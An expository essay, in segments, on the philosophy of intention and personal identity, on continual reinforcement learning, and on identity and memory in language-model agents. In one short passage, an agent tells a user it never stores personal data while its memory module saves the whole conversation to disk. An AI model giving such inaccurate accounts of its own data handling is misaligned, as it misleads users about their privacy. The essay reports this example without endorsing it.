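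Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. An intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but in the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.

David Gauthier, whom Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, holds that it can be rational to commit yourself to an action and then consider only actions compatible with that commitment, provided you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, since $990,000 is better than nothing. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would also drink, though DiGiovanni draws on Hedden's view to resist such reasoning in *Against dynamic consistency*.

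Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, places Bratman between Resolution, which Bratman thinks makes it too hard to change a plan, and Sophistication, which he thinks makes it too easy. On Bratman's No-Regret view, whether someone should stick to a plan depends on how they will see the matter once the plan is over. Someone who planned to stop at one glass of wine, and now wants a second, should refuse it if they would later regret having given in. In the toxin puzzle, a person who has already won the million for intending to drink the toxin won't regret pouring it away, so on this view they have no reason to drink it.

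Not drinking the toxin seems the better result. Gauthier gives a good reason to want to be the kind of person who drinks it, but by the afternoon that wish can have no further effect. However, a clear-headed follower of Bratman, like a follower of Hedden, will fail the midnight scan for an intention to drink and get no money.

### Changing sides

Bratman and Hedden disagree most sharply when reasons leave a choice open. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), the man decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He thinks neither value outweighs the other, so each decision reflects something he cares about. Bratman says the man governs himself at each moment but less so over time, because he has broken the connection between his earlier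 plan and his later one.

One might reply that present reasons usually stop people from switching endlessly. A student who can't choose between law and medicine has a new reason to prefer law after studying it for a year, because fewer years of study remain. But present reasons may not be enough when values are hard to compare. If the young man has made his mother's house slightly more comfortable, staying with her has become a little more attractive but not clearly better than fighting. He could keep changing his mind and accomplish neither, without any single choice being unreasonable.

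Bratman compares sticking to a plan with acting together with someone else. A person who chooses an interview strategy in the morning expects to fill in the details that evening, and then tries to fit them to the earlier plan. Two people painting a house together similarly fit their plans to each other. The parallel is only partial, since the evening's choices can't affect the morning's. For the same reason, Bratman rejects the idea that the earlier and later selves strike a bargain. Unlike a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the earlier self will never be around to respond if the later one defects.

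In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman explains the connection by a story in which the person expects to be swept along. Bratman thinks acting "together" with oneself is more basic than such a story. Both accounts show that people lose something of value when they keep changing their plans. Showing that this is irrational also requires showing that they have reason to want this kind of unity, and some may prefer to live more spontaneously.

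### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

Derek Parfit used cases like Pre's to argue that personal identity is less important than people suppose. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) says that identity consists only of physical and psychological continuity. Since psychological connections can be strong or weak, a promise may bind someone less if they have changed a great deal since making it.

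Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She argues that people must still regard themselves as unified, because they have to act. She begins with unity at a single moment, using the example of patients whose surgeons have cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. If the halves disagreed and tried to move the body in conflicting ways, the patient would accomplish nothing. Because they share one body, they have to reach one decision. Someone with conflicting desires similarly has to choose which to act on instead of waiting to see which wins.

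Korsgaard argues that agency also ties a person to their future self. Almost everything people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes time, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future, so anyone who chooses these things has to identify with the person who will carry them on. She concludes that "no clear content can be given to the idea of a merely present self" when we view a person as an agent. She thinks that someone is one person over time because they lead one life, which reverses the usual explanation.

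She compares a person with a state. A nation, in her sense, is a group with a common history, and it makes itself a state by adopting a way to settle conflicts and plan together. Her argument allows an agent to be something other than a single human body. A corporation can be an agent, and so could someone who was copied into a new body every year, if the copies carried on the same projects.

Korsgaard gives a good reason not to treat the present self as complete in itself, which is that a time-slice can't write a book or bring up a child. But Hedden can accept this and still hold that rationality applies to decisions made at an instant, since any longer course of action needs the cooperation of later selves. Korsgaard's argument is also stronger about the future than about the past. A student who begins a law degree has to identify with the later self who will finish it, but if she comes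 to see no point in the degree, it doesn't follow that her earlier choice binds her.

Her account does offer a way to distinguish changes of mind from altered memories. She thinks people can change drastically and remain themselves if they bring the change about. Someone who chooses surgery to overcome cowardice is the author of the result, but someone altered by a mad surgeon is not. The traveller who forgets the sea has also had a change imposed from outside, though it affects only one memory.

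### Predicting a person and advising one

None of these theories is primarily a prediction of what people will believe, and the arguments for them use imagined cases, not experiments. Hedden's theory would often fail as a prediction, because many people would probably trust a vivid memory of the mountains, whatever they knew about the guardians. Conditionalization would do worse for travellers who came by the sea, because it would predict that they remain certain of a journey they no longer remember. A simple state model that included travellers' present memories would predict that they describe the mountains whichever road they took.

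Bratman's theory is more useful for prediction. An observer who knows only that the theatre-goer would enjoy the quartet more will expect a change of plan, but one who also knows that this person intends to go to the theatre and does not readily reconsider will expect them to go. That is a reason to include intentions in a model of people, but not a reason to look beyond their present state. Yesterday's decision is useful to the observer mainly as evidence of today's intention, which nobody can see directly.

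Hedden's view gives advice about belief that people can follow using what they have in mind at the time, which is an advantage. Its advice about plans is less helpful to the young man, since it gives him no reason to stop changing sides as long as each choice is reasonable when he makes it. Bratman's theory at least gives him a reason to stay with his mother once he has decided to.

Korsgaard, following Kant, separates these two uses of a theory. We can view our actions as events to explain and predict, or as choices to make and justify, and she thinks neither view can replace the other. A friend who knows the young man well might be right to predict that he will join the Free French within a month, but the young man can't use that prediction to decide whether he should.

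## A learner that never stops learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. It has traditionally treated learning as finished once the agent has found the best policy for a problem.

### Why the solution needs no memory

In a Markov decision process, a policy can depend on the whole history, on the present state alone, or on anything in between. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the easiest policies to use always take the same action in the same state. With three states and two actions, there are only 2³ = 8 such policies. Yet a policy of this kind is always optimal, provided there are finitely many states and actions and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones.

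This follows from the Markov property. If two histories end in the same state, the agent faces the same probabilities from then on, so anything it could achieve after one history it could also achieve after the other. The best total reward it can expect, V(s), therefore depends only on the state s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here T gives the probability of each next state, r is the immediate reward, and the discount factor γ, which is below one, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the agent takes an action that achieves this maximum at each of the first n steps and acts optimally afterwards, it gets V(s). Rewards after those n steps have a weight of at most γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an agent that always takes such actions also gets V(s).

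An agent that doesn't know T and r needs experience to find this mapping, but the experience is not part of the solution. An agent that started with the right mapping would act exactly as well as one that had spent years learning it.

### Two levers

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the rewards swap with probability 0.01 after each pull. The agent sees only the reward it receives. If it always pulls the left lever, it averages 0.5 per pull. It gets the same average if it chooses between the levers at random with any fixed probabilities.

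An agent that stays after a win and shifts after a loss earns 0.99 per pull on average. The agent can tell from either result which lever was paying, and that lever is still paying at the next pull with probability 0.99. Nothing the agent can observe predicts a swap, so no rule does better. The agent has to remember only one bit, the lever to pull next.

A reactive mapping does equally well if the last action and reward count as its input. The four combinations of lever and reward are then the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, and "stay after a win, shift after a loss" is the optimal mapping. Under this description the agent learns nothing, because its mapping never changes. But if the only policies we recognise are "pull left" and "pull right", the agent has to learn again after every swap.

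### Learning relative to a basis

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) build this choice of description into their definition. Informally, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. To make this exact, they choose a set of agents, called a basis, which might contain one agent for each setting of the weights in a particular neural network. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each history, and that member chooses the action. An agent can stop learning if, after some possible history, it acts like a single member of the basis for ever. The problem is continual, relative to the basis, if no optimal agent ever does this.

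The levers are a continual problem when the basis is "always left" and "always right", but not when we add "stay after a win, shift after a loss". Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, changing the basis can turn any continual problem into one that isn't. They argue that this doesn't make the definition empty, because practical limits constrain the choice of basis. Engineers can build networks only up to a certain size, and their training methods can adjust the weights only in certain ways.

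This is a good defence for engineers, who usually know which network they are training. But it means that whether an agent is still learning depends on more than the agent itself. Abel and colleagues also define an agent as a mapping from histories to actions, and this mapping stays the same however much the agent learns.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another world replaces the current one, without any signal to the agent. Both agents estimate the value of each action in each place and adjust the estimate after each step. One always moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence, while the other makes smaller and smaller adjustments until it stops. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept adjusting earned more, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. Smaller adjustments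 make an agent slower to respond to a change. If a thousand past rewards average 0.5, a new reward of 1 raises the average only to 0.5005, whereas moving a tenth of the way towards 1 raises the estimate to 0.55.

### Four foundations and their replacements

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual framework works against continual learning in four ways, and propose a replacement for each part:

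| Usual foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| The world is a Markov decision process | The world is a history process |
| The goal is a fixed product, such as an optimal policy | The goal is good behaviour in response to experience |
| The measure of success is the expected sum of rewards | The measure is how well the agent did, in hindsight, in the situations it reached |
| Test tasks come in episodes that start afresh | Test tasks have no resets and no obvious Markov state |

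They think the usual foundations support one another. Researchers who want an optimal policy tend to assume a world that has one, and then design test tasks to match. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, trained on a game it could restart as often as necessary, then competed with a fixed policy.

In a history process, the probability of the next observation can depend on the entire history and the latest action. The agent may never return to an earlier situation. Training and testing are no longer separate phases, because at every step the agent has trained on all its past experience and will be tested on everything that follows.

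### Judging an agent in hindsight

It may seem impossible to promise anything about an agent in a world with no assumed regularities. Bowling and Elelimy's solution is to compare the agent with alternatives after the event, from the histories it actually reached. A deviation φ is a systematic change to its policy, such as replacing it with "always pull right". The agent's regret for not having made that change is

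ρ = (1/T) Σₜ (Gₜ(φ) − Gₜ).

Gₜ is the discounted reward the agent could expect over a fixed number of steps from its situation at time t, and Gₜ(φ) is the reward it could have expected with the deviation φ. An agent adapts well if, in any environment, its regret tends to zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

In a longer paper with the same title, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states. Staying in the first gives a reward of 1 a step, staying in the second gives 2, and switching gives −10. The discount factor γ is one half. An agent that starts in the second state can earn 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 by never leaving. But if it explores and ends up in the first state, it can earn 2 by staying, whereas going back is worth −10 + 4/2 = −8. If it were always compared with an agent that never left, staying would count as a failure. Deviation regret compares the agent's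 behaviour only with the best it could do from its current state. If γ were above 11/12, going back would be worth more than staying, and an agent that stayed would have regret.

The result also depends on which deviations we consider. An agent that always pulls the left lever has no long-run regret for not always pulling the right lever, because each pays half the time. If we also consider "stay after a win, shift after a loss", the agent's regret one step ahead is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. Requiring low regret in every environment does force agents to learn, since always pulling left would fail if the right lever always paid. But an agent could have low regret against fixed choices in every environment and still earn only 0.5 on the swapping levers.

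An agent can estimate its regret without trying the deviation separately. If it randomly pulls the right lever a tenth of the time, it can estimate the next-step reward from always pulling that lever by counting each reward from it ten times and ignoring the rest. Elelimy and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the true regret if every action always has at least some minimum probability. However, a single ten-step sequence may need a weight of 10¹⁰, so the estimates could take an impractical amount of data.

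They also accept that regret cannot be used to rank agents. Suppose an agent must make its first choice without knowing whether it leads to rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to Go against a strong opponent. An agent that ends up playing rock-paper-scissors will earn more reward than one that ends up playing Go, even if the Go player is much better at learning. Deviation regret measures how well each agent adapts to its own game, so comparing the two agents' scores makes little sense.

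Elelimy and colleagues removed the resets from a simulated swimming task and trained agents on it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All ten runs improved at first, but every agent had lost its ability to learn after about 20 million steps. The researchers had saved copies of the networks during training, and once an agent had failed, the best saved copy would almost always have received more reward from the same point.

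This is good evidence that regret can detect a failure the agent had the capacity to avoid. It is weaker evidence for continual learning itself, because the better policy was a frozen copy, and continuing to learn with an unsuitable algorithm can be worse than stopping.

### When a bounded agent has converged

In a Markov decision process, we can say that an agent has converged when its behaviour in each environment state stops changing. A history process has no such states, so in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel and colleagues propose two definitions of convergence for agents with finitely many internal states.

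Convergence in behaviour depends on the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce everything the agent might do from now on in its environment. The agent has converged when this number can no longer fall. For example, an agent that pulls each of two levers ten times, and then sticks with whichever paid more, needs many states at first to keep count, but only one after the twentieth pull.

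The agent that stays after a win and shifts after a loss always needs two states, so it has converged from the start, even though it never stops changing levers. Every bounded agent eventually converges in this sense, because the number of states it needs can only fall and can't go below one. The final number is more informative than the fact that an agent converges, since it is one for an agent that settles on a single lever and at most the number of possible observations for an agent that settles on a reactive mapping.

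Convergence in performance depends on what Abel and colleagues call distortion, the largest difference in expected performance between two visits to the same internal state. The agent has converged when this difference can shrink no further. If performance means the expected next reward, the agent that stays or shifts has an expected reward of 0.99 at every step after its first pull, so its distortion is zero. An agent that always pulls left has only one internal state, but its expected reward is 0.99 if the left lever has just paid and 0.01 if it hasn't. Its distortion stays at 0.98 because the world keeps changing in a way its state doesn't record. If performance means the long-run average reward instead, the agent that always pulls left has an expected performance of 0.5 after any history, so its distortion is zero.

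Q-learning, the method used in the grid worlds, has a standard proof that it converges on the right values, but the proof requires its adjustments to keep shrinking. A bounded agent can't shrink them forever, because it has only finitely many states in which to record the size of the next one. Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning could match the standard result.

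### The case for keeping Markov decision processes

A history process, like an agent, becomes Markov if we take the whole history as its state. It is then a Markov decision process, and with discounted rewards and finitely many actions and observations, it too has an optimal policy. Bowling and Elelimy therefore go too far when they say that the environments of interest should not allow a fixed optimal policy. Elelimy and colleagues make the more defensible claim that an agent much smaller than its world could not represent, compute or store such a policy.

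An agent that uses its whole history as its state never returns to the same state, so it has no earlier experience of its current state to learn from. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes this choice as always sufficient but not very useful, because it makes the environment hard or impossible to learn. After 20 pulls there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible histories, and the agent has seen only one of them. An agent that uses only its last lever and reward keeps returning to the same four states.

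Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, offers a better defence. Even if we map histories to a small set of states that don't have the Markov property, we can still construct a Markov decision process on those states. Hutter proves that its solution approximately solves the original problem if the original problem's best policy and its values can both be approximately expressed as functions of those states. For example, suppose something a robot did long ago determines whether its next room is red or blue, but each action is worth the same in either room. The robot can't predict the colour from a state that leaves out the old action, but it can still act equally well.

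This may explain why algorithms designed for Markov decision processes sometimes work well on other problems. It also means that those algorithms won't necessarily fail just because the world isn't Markov. But someone still has to find a suitable set of states, and Hutter says it isn't obvious that the theorems will lead to better algorithms.

Kumar et al. (2025) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limited computation restricts the information an agent can use, so it can have reason to keep learning even in a stationary environment. A robot with room for only one map, for instance, would do well to redraw it each time it entered a different building, even if the buildings stayed the same.

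### Learning after deployment

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies these arguments to systems in everyday use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi criticise the common practice of training a system, fixing its policy and retraining it when performance drops. They argue that a deployed system should keep learning if it can't reach an optimal policy but still receives a reliable reward signal. A program that has solved draughts can stop learning, but a recommendation system should continue because its recommendations change its users' tastes. Conditions and goals can also change for other reasons, and situations can arise that the training didn't cover.

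One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it on users' responses every one and a half to two hours. After the switch to this method, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Another example is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021, which kept learning how to match drivers with passengers and produced more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

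These results show that continual learning can work commercially, but they don't isolate its contribution. Isolating it would require comparing each system with a frozen copy that had the same earlier training. Behdin and colleagues made this comparison in a simulation where an agent had to swing a pendulum up and keep it upright. With an ordinary pendulum, copies frozen late enough in training matched the agent that kept learning. When rust gradually stiffened the joint, the frozen copies got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough.

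Engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but Behdin and colleagues argue that it may become unsafe as the world changes, and that adapting to new safety rules also requires learning. This is a fair objection to relying on old tests, but tests can go out of date even faster when the policy itself keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues therefore recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Lyft tested its system by switching between it and another policy in live use before introducing it worldwide.

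Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can itself be a form of continual learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, and they want the agent to decide instead. Whether Cursor Tab keeps learning depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Each released model is fixed until the next one replaces it, so the models alone are a series of finished policies. If the agent also includes the process that collects users' responses and trains the next model, it has been learning all along.

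## Language-model agents

In most language models, as in each released version of Cursor Tab, training sets the weights, which then stay the same during use. Given a text, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls a model of this kind a stateless inference engine and contrasts it with an agent that runs the model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Such an agent may keep a transcript, write itself notes and reopen its files days later. The same system is therefore both a fixed mapping from texts to probabilities and something with a growing memory.

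### A chain whose states are texts

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any model with a finite window is a Markov chain whose states are texts. Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the window holds three. There are two texts of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, which makes 14 states. From "0", the chain can move only to "00" or "01". The text "011" fills the window, so the model drops the oldest token when it adds a new one, and the next state is "110" or "111".

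Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on 40 digits, where each digit depended on whether the previous three had an even sum. They then found the whole 14 × 14 matrix by giving the network each of the 14 texts. A chain like this has the same long-run distribution whatever prompt it starts from. How quickly the network reached that distribution depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. It took about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not reached the distribution after a million steps.

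GPT-3 (2020) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so its Markov chain has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the chain's transition matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. GPT-3 was trained on only 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

The advantage of this description is that theorems about Markov chains apply to every language model, whatever its architecture. Zekri and colleagues use it to prove bounds on how well models generalise from their training text. However, their theorem about forgetting the prompt has almost no practical content for a large model. After n tokens, the distance from the long-run distribution is at most

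(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where K is the length of the window and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. For GPT-3, the probabilities of reaching each of the 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible windows add up to one, so ε can't be more than 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸. The bound stays close to one until the model has filled its window at least 10⁹⁶²⁷ times.

The chain also predicts little by itself, because its state is just the recent history. The same description fits a program that types at random as well as it fits GPT-3. Berman and colleagues could estimate a fly's matrix by counting transitions, but the only practical way to find an entry in GPT-3's matrix is to run GPT-3. The predictions come from the network, which can compute any row of the matrix from its 175 billion weights.

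Once an agent can use files, its texts alone no longer form a Markov chain. Suppose the window contains the same text on two different days, and the agent's next step is to open its notes. What follows depends on what the agent wrote in them, which can't be determined from the text. The Markov property holds again only if each state includes the files, which serve the same purpose as the chalk marks in the tiger problem.

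### Beliefs inside the network

A good predictor can treat two texts alike if they have the same implications for everything that might follow. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after any sequence, just as one can calculate the right belief about the tiger after any series of growls.

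One process they describe repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random digit comes next, but one who has seen only "10" can't tell whether the random digit was the 1 or the 0. Both should give the next digit an even chance of being 0. The digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", but has a one in four chance of being 0 following "10". An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit would lose information that helps predict the one after it.

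To find out whether transformers make such distinctions, Shai and colleagues used a process that produces two random digits and then their exclusive or. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. They compared distances between the network's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) with distances between the ideal beliefs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result was 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions.

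In another process, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues projected the network's 64 activations onto a plane and found nearly the same fractal. The projection also worked for texts they had not used to fit it, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which text.

The results from Shai and colleagues are strong evidence that small transformers represent beliefs about a hidden process, even though they are trained only to predict the next token. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because the processes studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

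Later research has found plans inside a large model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a case in which Claude had to write a second line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude had written any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

These beliefs and plans are internal states, but the model can recompute them from the text. A transformer saves intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache. When a conversation moves to another server, companies usually leave the cache behind, and the new server rebuilds it, apart from small rounding differences, by running the model over the transcript. Losing the cache therefore causes a delay but has almost no effect on what the model will do, although its behaviour can change greatly if the transcript is lost.

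The cache still affects behaviour while it exists. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B, a model with downloadable weights, to claim to be conscious. Without altering the text, they edited the cached results for the model's own turns to resemble those of an ordinary assistant, then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. A mapping from texts to probabilities can't predict this difference, just as the thermostat's history mapping couldn't predict the effect of a power cut. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript would undo the edit.

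### Five scores for an agent's identity

Because an agent has to reconstruct itself from text, it may differ each time. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes five ways to measure these differences. Its agents are language models with a prompt that assigns a name, a role and other attributes. Some also have tools or a memory.

| Measure | How Perrier and Bennett define it |
|---|---|
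| Identifiability | The share of fresh copies that describe themselves nearly as the prompt intends |
| Continuity | The share of questions about earlier turns that the agent answers correctly |
| Consistency | The share of pairs of answers to reworded questions that agree |
| Persistence | How similar the agent's accounts of itself and its goals are from one session to the next |
| Recovery | How much of a deliberate disturbance a correction undoes |

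For continuity, they might tell the agent that its ID is 2934 and ask for the ID three turns later. The formula for recovery is

R = 1 − d(recovered, original) / d(disturbed, original),

where d is the distance between two descriptions. If a misleading prompt moves the agent 0.4 from its original description and a correction brings it back to within 0.1, recovery is 0.75.

Perrier and Bennett ran five experiments with GPT-4o-mini, and every score in their results table is either 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five because the agent failed to state its name and role reliably. Consistency was 1 in four experiments but 0 in the one designed to challenge it with reworded factual questions. In one experiment, the agent's role and version had changed considerably by the sixth turn, while its directive and catchphrase stayed fairly stable.

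We can conclude little about agents in general from these results. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Perrier and Bennett suggest that a less strict measure of identifiability might detect some identity where they found none.

A more basic problem with the persistence score is that it rewards gradual change instead of small change, because it divides the change between consecutive sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. Suppose one agent words its self-description slightly differently each time, so that any two versions are 0.01 apart. Its score is close to 0. Another agent moves 0.1 further from its original description in each of ten steps, ending up 1.0 away. It scores 0.9, although it has changed a hundred times as much.

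Perrier and Bennett also tested whether a stable identity helps with planning. The agents had to choose tools for each stage of a plan while another model inserted distracting text. In one experiment, some agents could retrieve stored memories and others had only a short recent context. Both groups had perfect persistence scores, but the agents with retrieval chose worse tools and described the stages less accurately, so being able to recall their identity evidently wasn't enough to help them plan.

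### Commitments that are never active together

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) offers a theory that could explain this. In this theory, a commitment is active at a given step only if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. For example, a rule in a file that the agent hasn't loaded is stored but not active.

Two scores measure persistence over short windows of steps. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which each commitment is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all the commitments are active at the same step. Strong persistence can never be higher than weak persistence, but it can be much lower.

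Suppose a financial agent has to remember that its client needs the money next year and that it must never recommend speculative assets. It loads the client's deadline on even-numbered steps and the rule on odd-numbered steps. Each commitment is active once in any two consecutive steps, so weak persistence is 1, but the two are never active together, so strong persistence is 0. The agent would answer correctly if asked about either commitment at the right step, but it would never consider both at once when choosing an investment.

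Retrieval can cause this problem because it usually selects stored text that resembles the current query. A question about investments may not resemble the agent's safety rules, and a search may also return outdated or contradictory descriptions of the agent. Perrier and Bennett report no measurements of either score, so it is unknown how often real agents fail in this way, or whether this is why retrieval led to worse plans in 2025. Even strong persistence wouldn't guarantee good decisions, because, as Perrier and Bennett note, models use long texts unevenly and can fail to use text in the window.

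Classical belief-desire-intention agents avoid the problem by design. These programs, which grew out of Bratman's theory of planning, keep their beliefs, goals and intentions in lasting data structures and consult them together when they act, so they don't depend on a search to find their own intentions. Such a program could also read its name from a fixed field and score 1 for identifiability every time. It can still have false beliefs or bad rules.

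A language-model agent can get part of this benefit by putting the same text into every prompt. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A document called the Card lists eleven values and describes Ada's voice and way of reasoning. Ada's software puts a fixed statement of identity into every call to the model and adds the Card to every session, so the Card's commitments are all present whenever Ada acts. Ada's other memories are present only when the software retrieves them as relevant.

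*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on details such as how the surrounding software writes out its memory. Two ways of recording the same state are interchangeable in an ordinary state model, but they may lead a language-model agent to act differently, so a list of the facts in its memory doesn't fully describe its state.

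The agent's description of itself can also differ from what its software does. In one of Perrier and Bennett's examples, an agent tells a user that it never stores personal data while its memory module saves the whole conversation to disk. The model has no access to the setting that would make its statement true.

### What might persist

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that people who talk to an agent like Ada for weeks are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) that Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs.

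According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers wants a candidate to process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, actually have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and form a single system. The weights fit these criteria poorly because they don't change when a user tells the model something, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular machine fits no better, because one conversation may pass through several data centres and one machine handles many conversations at once.

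A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines it uses. This fits most conversations, but some services send easy questions in a conversation to one model and hard ones to another. Chalmers therefore prefers a thread, a series of instances where each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue when the model changes.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that users are under an illusion and that nothing of the right kind persists. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where passing on a full transcript wouldn't turn the new doctor into the old one. The post replies that the comparison would be fair only if each new doctor had exactly the same brain and history of experiences as the last, as two runs of one model do. In that case,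 it is much less clear that the patient has lost anything.

Beckmann and Butlin add that the cache connects each step to earlier ones far more richly than the transcript does. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. As long as the cache survives, this answers Birch's claim that only a text connects the steps. But a server can rebuild the cache from the transcript and the weights alone, so the cache contains no further information about the conversation. Whether the agent persists through the rebuilding depends on whether its mental states have to last or can be reconstructed.

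The same facts about the cache count against threads. A new model can't use the old model's cache, so it builds its own from the transcript. If the switch came after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model might never plan to end the line on "rabbit", and could end it with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two successive minds. Congdon would expect the text to remain coherent even if two models alternated at every token. A thread would then change models thousands of times in a single conversation, so Congdon thinks that threads, if they exist, exist only at the level of single tokens.

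Another possibility is that the character persists. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters exist in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one model. They compare a character to a glider in the Game of Life, which is a real pattern because predictions that refer to the glider can be much shorter than ones that list every cell. They think it is plausible to say that a character has beliefs if treating it that way makes the conversation easier to predict, even when several models produce its words.

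Keeling and Street accept that the same test has to exclude some characters. Two people playing *Dungeons & Dragons* can make a queen and a bard behave predictably, but only two minds are present, because the players' own minds explain the game more simply. Keeling and Street deny that a language model's characters can be excluded for the same reason. Their view depends on this difference, since a model that chooses to play a helpful assistant would correspond to a player.

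Research on models' internal activations provides stronger evidence for characters. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from roles like a typical assistant to fantastical ones such as demons. In a conversation designed to make a model claim to be conscious, its activations drifted away from the assistant end, and the claims disappeared when the researchers limited this drift.

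A character of this kind resembles the hidden states that Ashwood and colleagues inferred in mice, since it changes how the system responds to many inputs. However, it isn't always active. Beckmann and Butlin found that while the model processed the user's words, its activations on the main dimension were almost the same whichever character was giving the answers. The cache-editing experiment suggests that the model recovers its character partly from its own earlier turns. The evidence for separate characters with clear boundaries is still limited and comes mostly from a few models.

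### Wiping, copying and moving a memory

The candidates differ most clearly in cases that involve an agent's memory. The table applies each candidate to four such cases. In the first, the user starts a new conversation but the agent keeps its notes. In the others, someone deletes the notes and transcript, gives a second run of the same model a copy of them, or moves them to a different model.

| What persists | New conversation | Memory wiped | Memory copied | Memory moved to another model |
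|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | same agent | same agent | one agent running twice | different agent |
| A running instance | different agent | different agent | two agents | different agent |
| A conversation thread | different agent | different agent | two branches | same agent |
| A character in a conversation | different agent | different agent | two characters | same if the pattern continues |
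| A character within a model | same if it reappears | same if it reappears | one character appearing twice | different agent |
| The model with its memory | same agent | different agent | two agents | different agent |
| The memory alone | same agent | different agent | two agents | same agent |

Copying an agent raises the same problem as Parfit's teletransporter. If two instances receive the same history, each is a successor of the original, but they can't both be identical to it once they differ. Chalmers leans towards a psychological view of identity, in which memory and continuity matter more than the physical system. On that view, each branch has an equally good claim to being the original.

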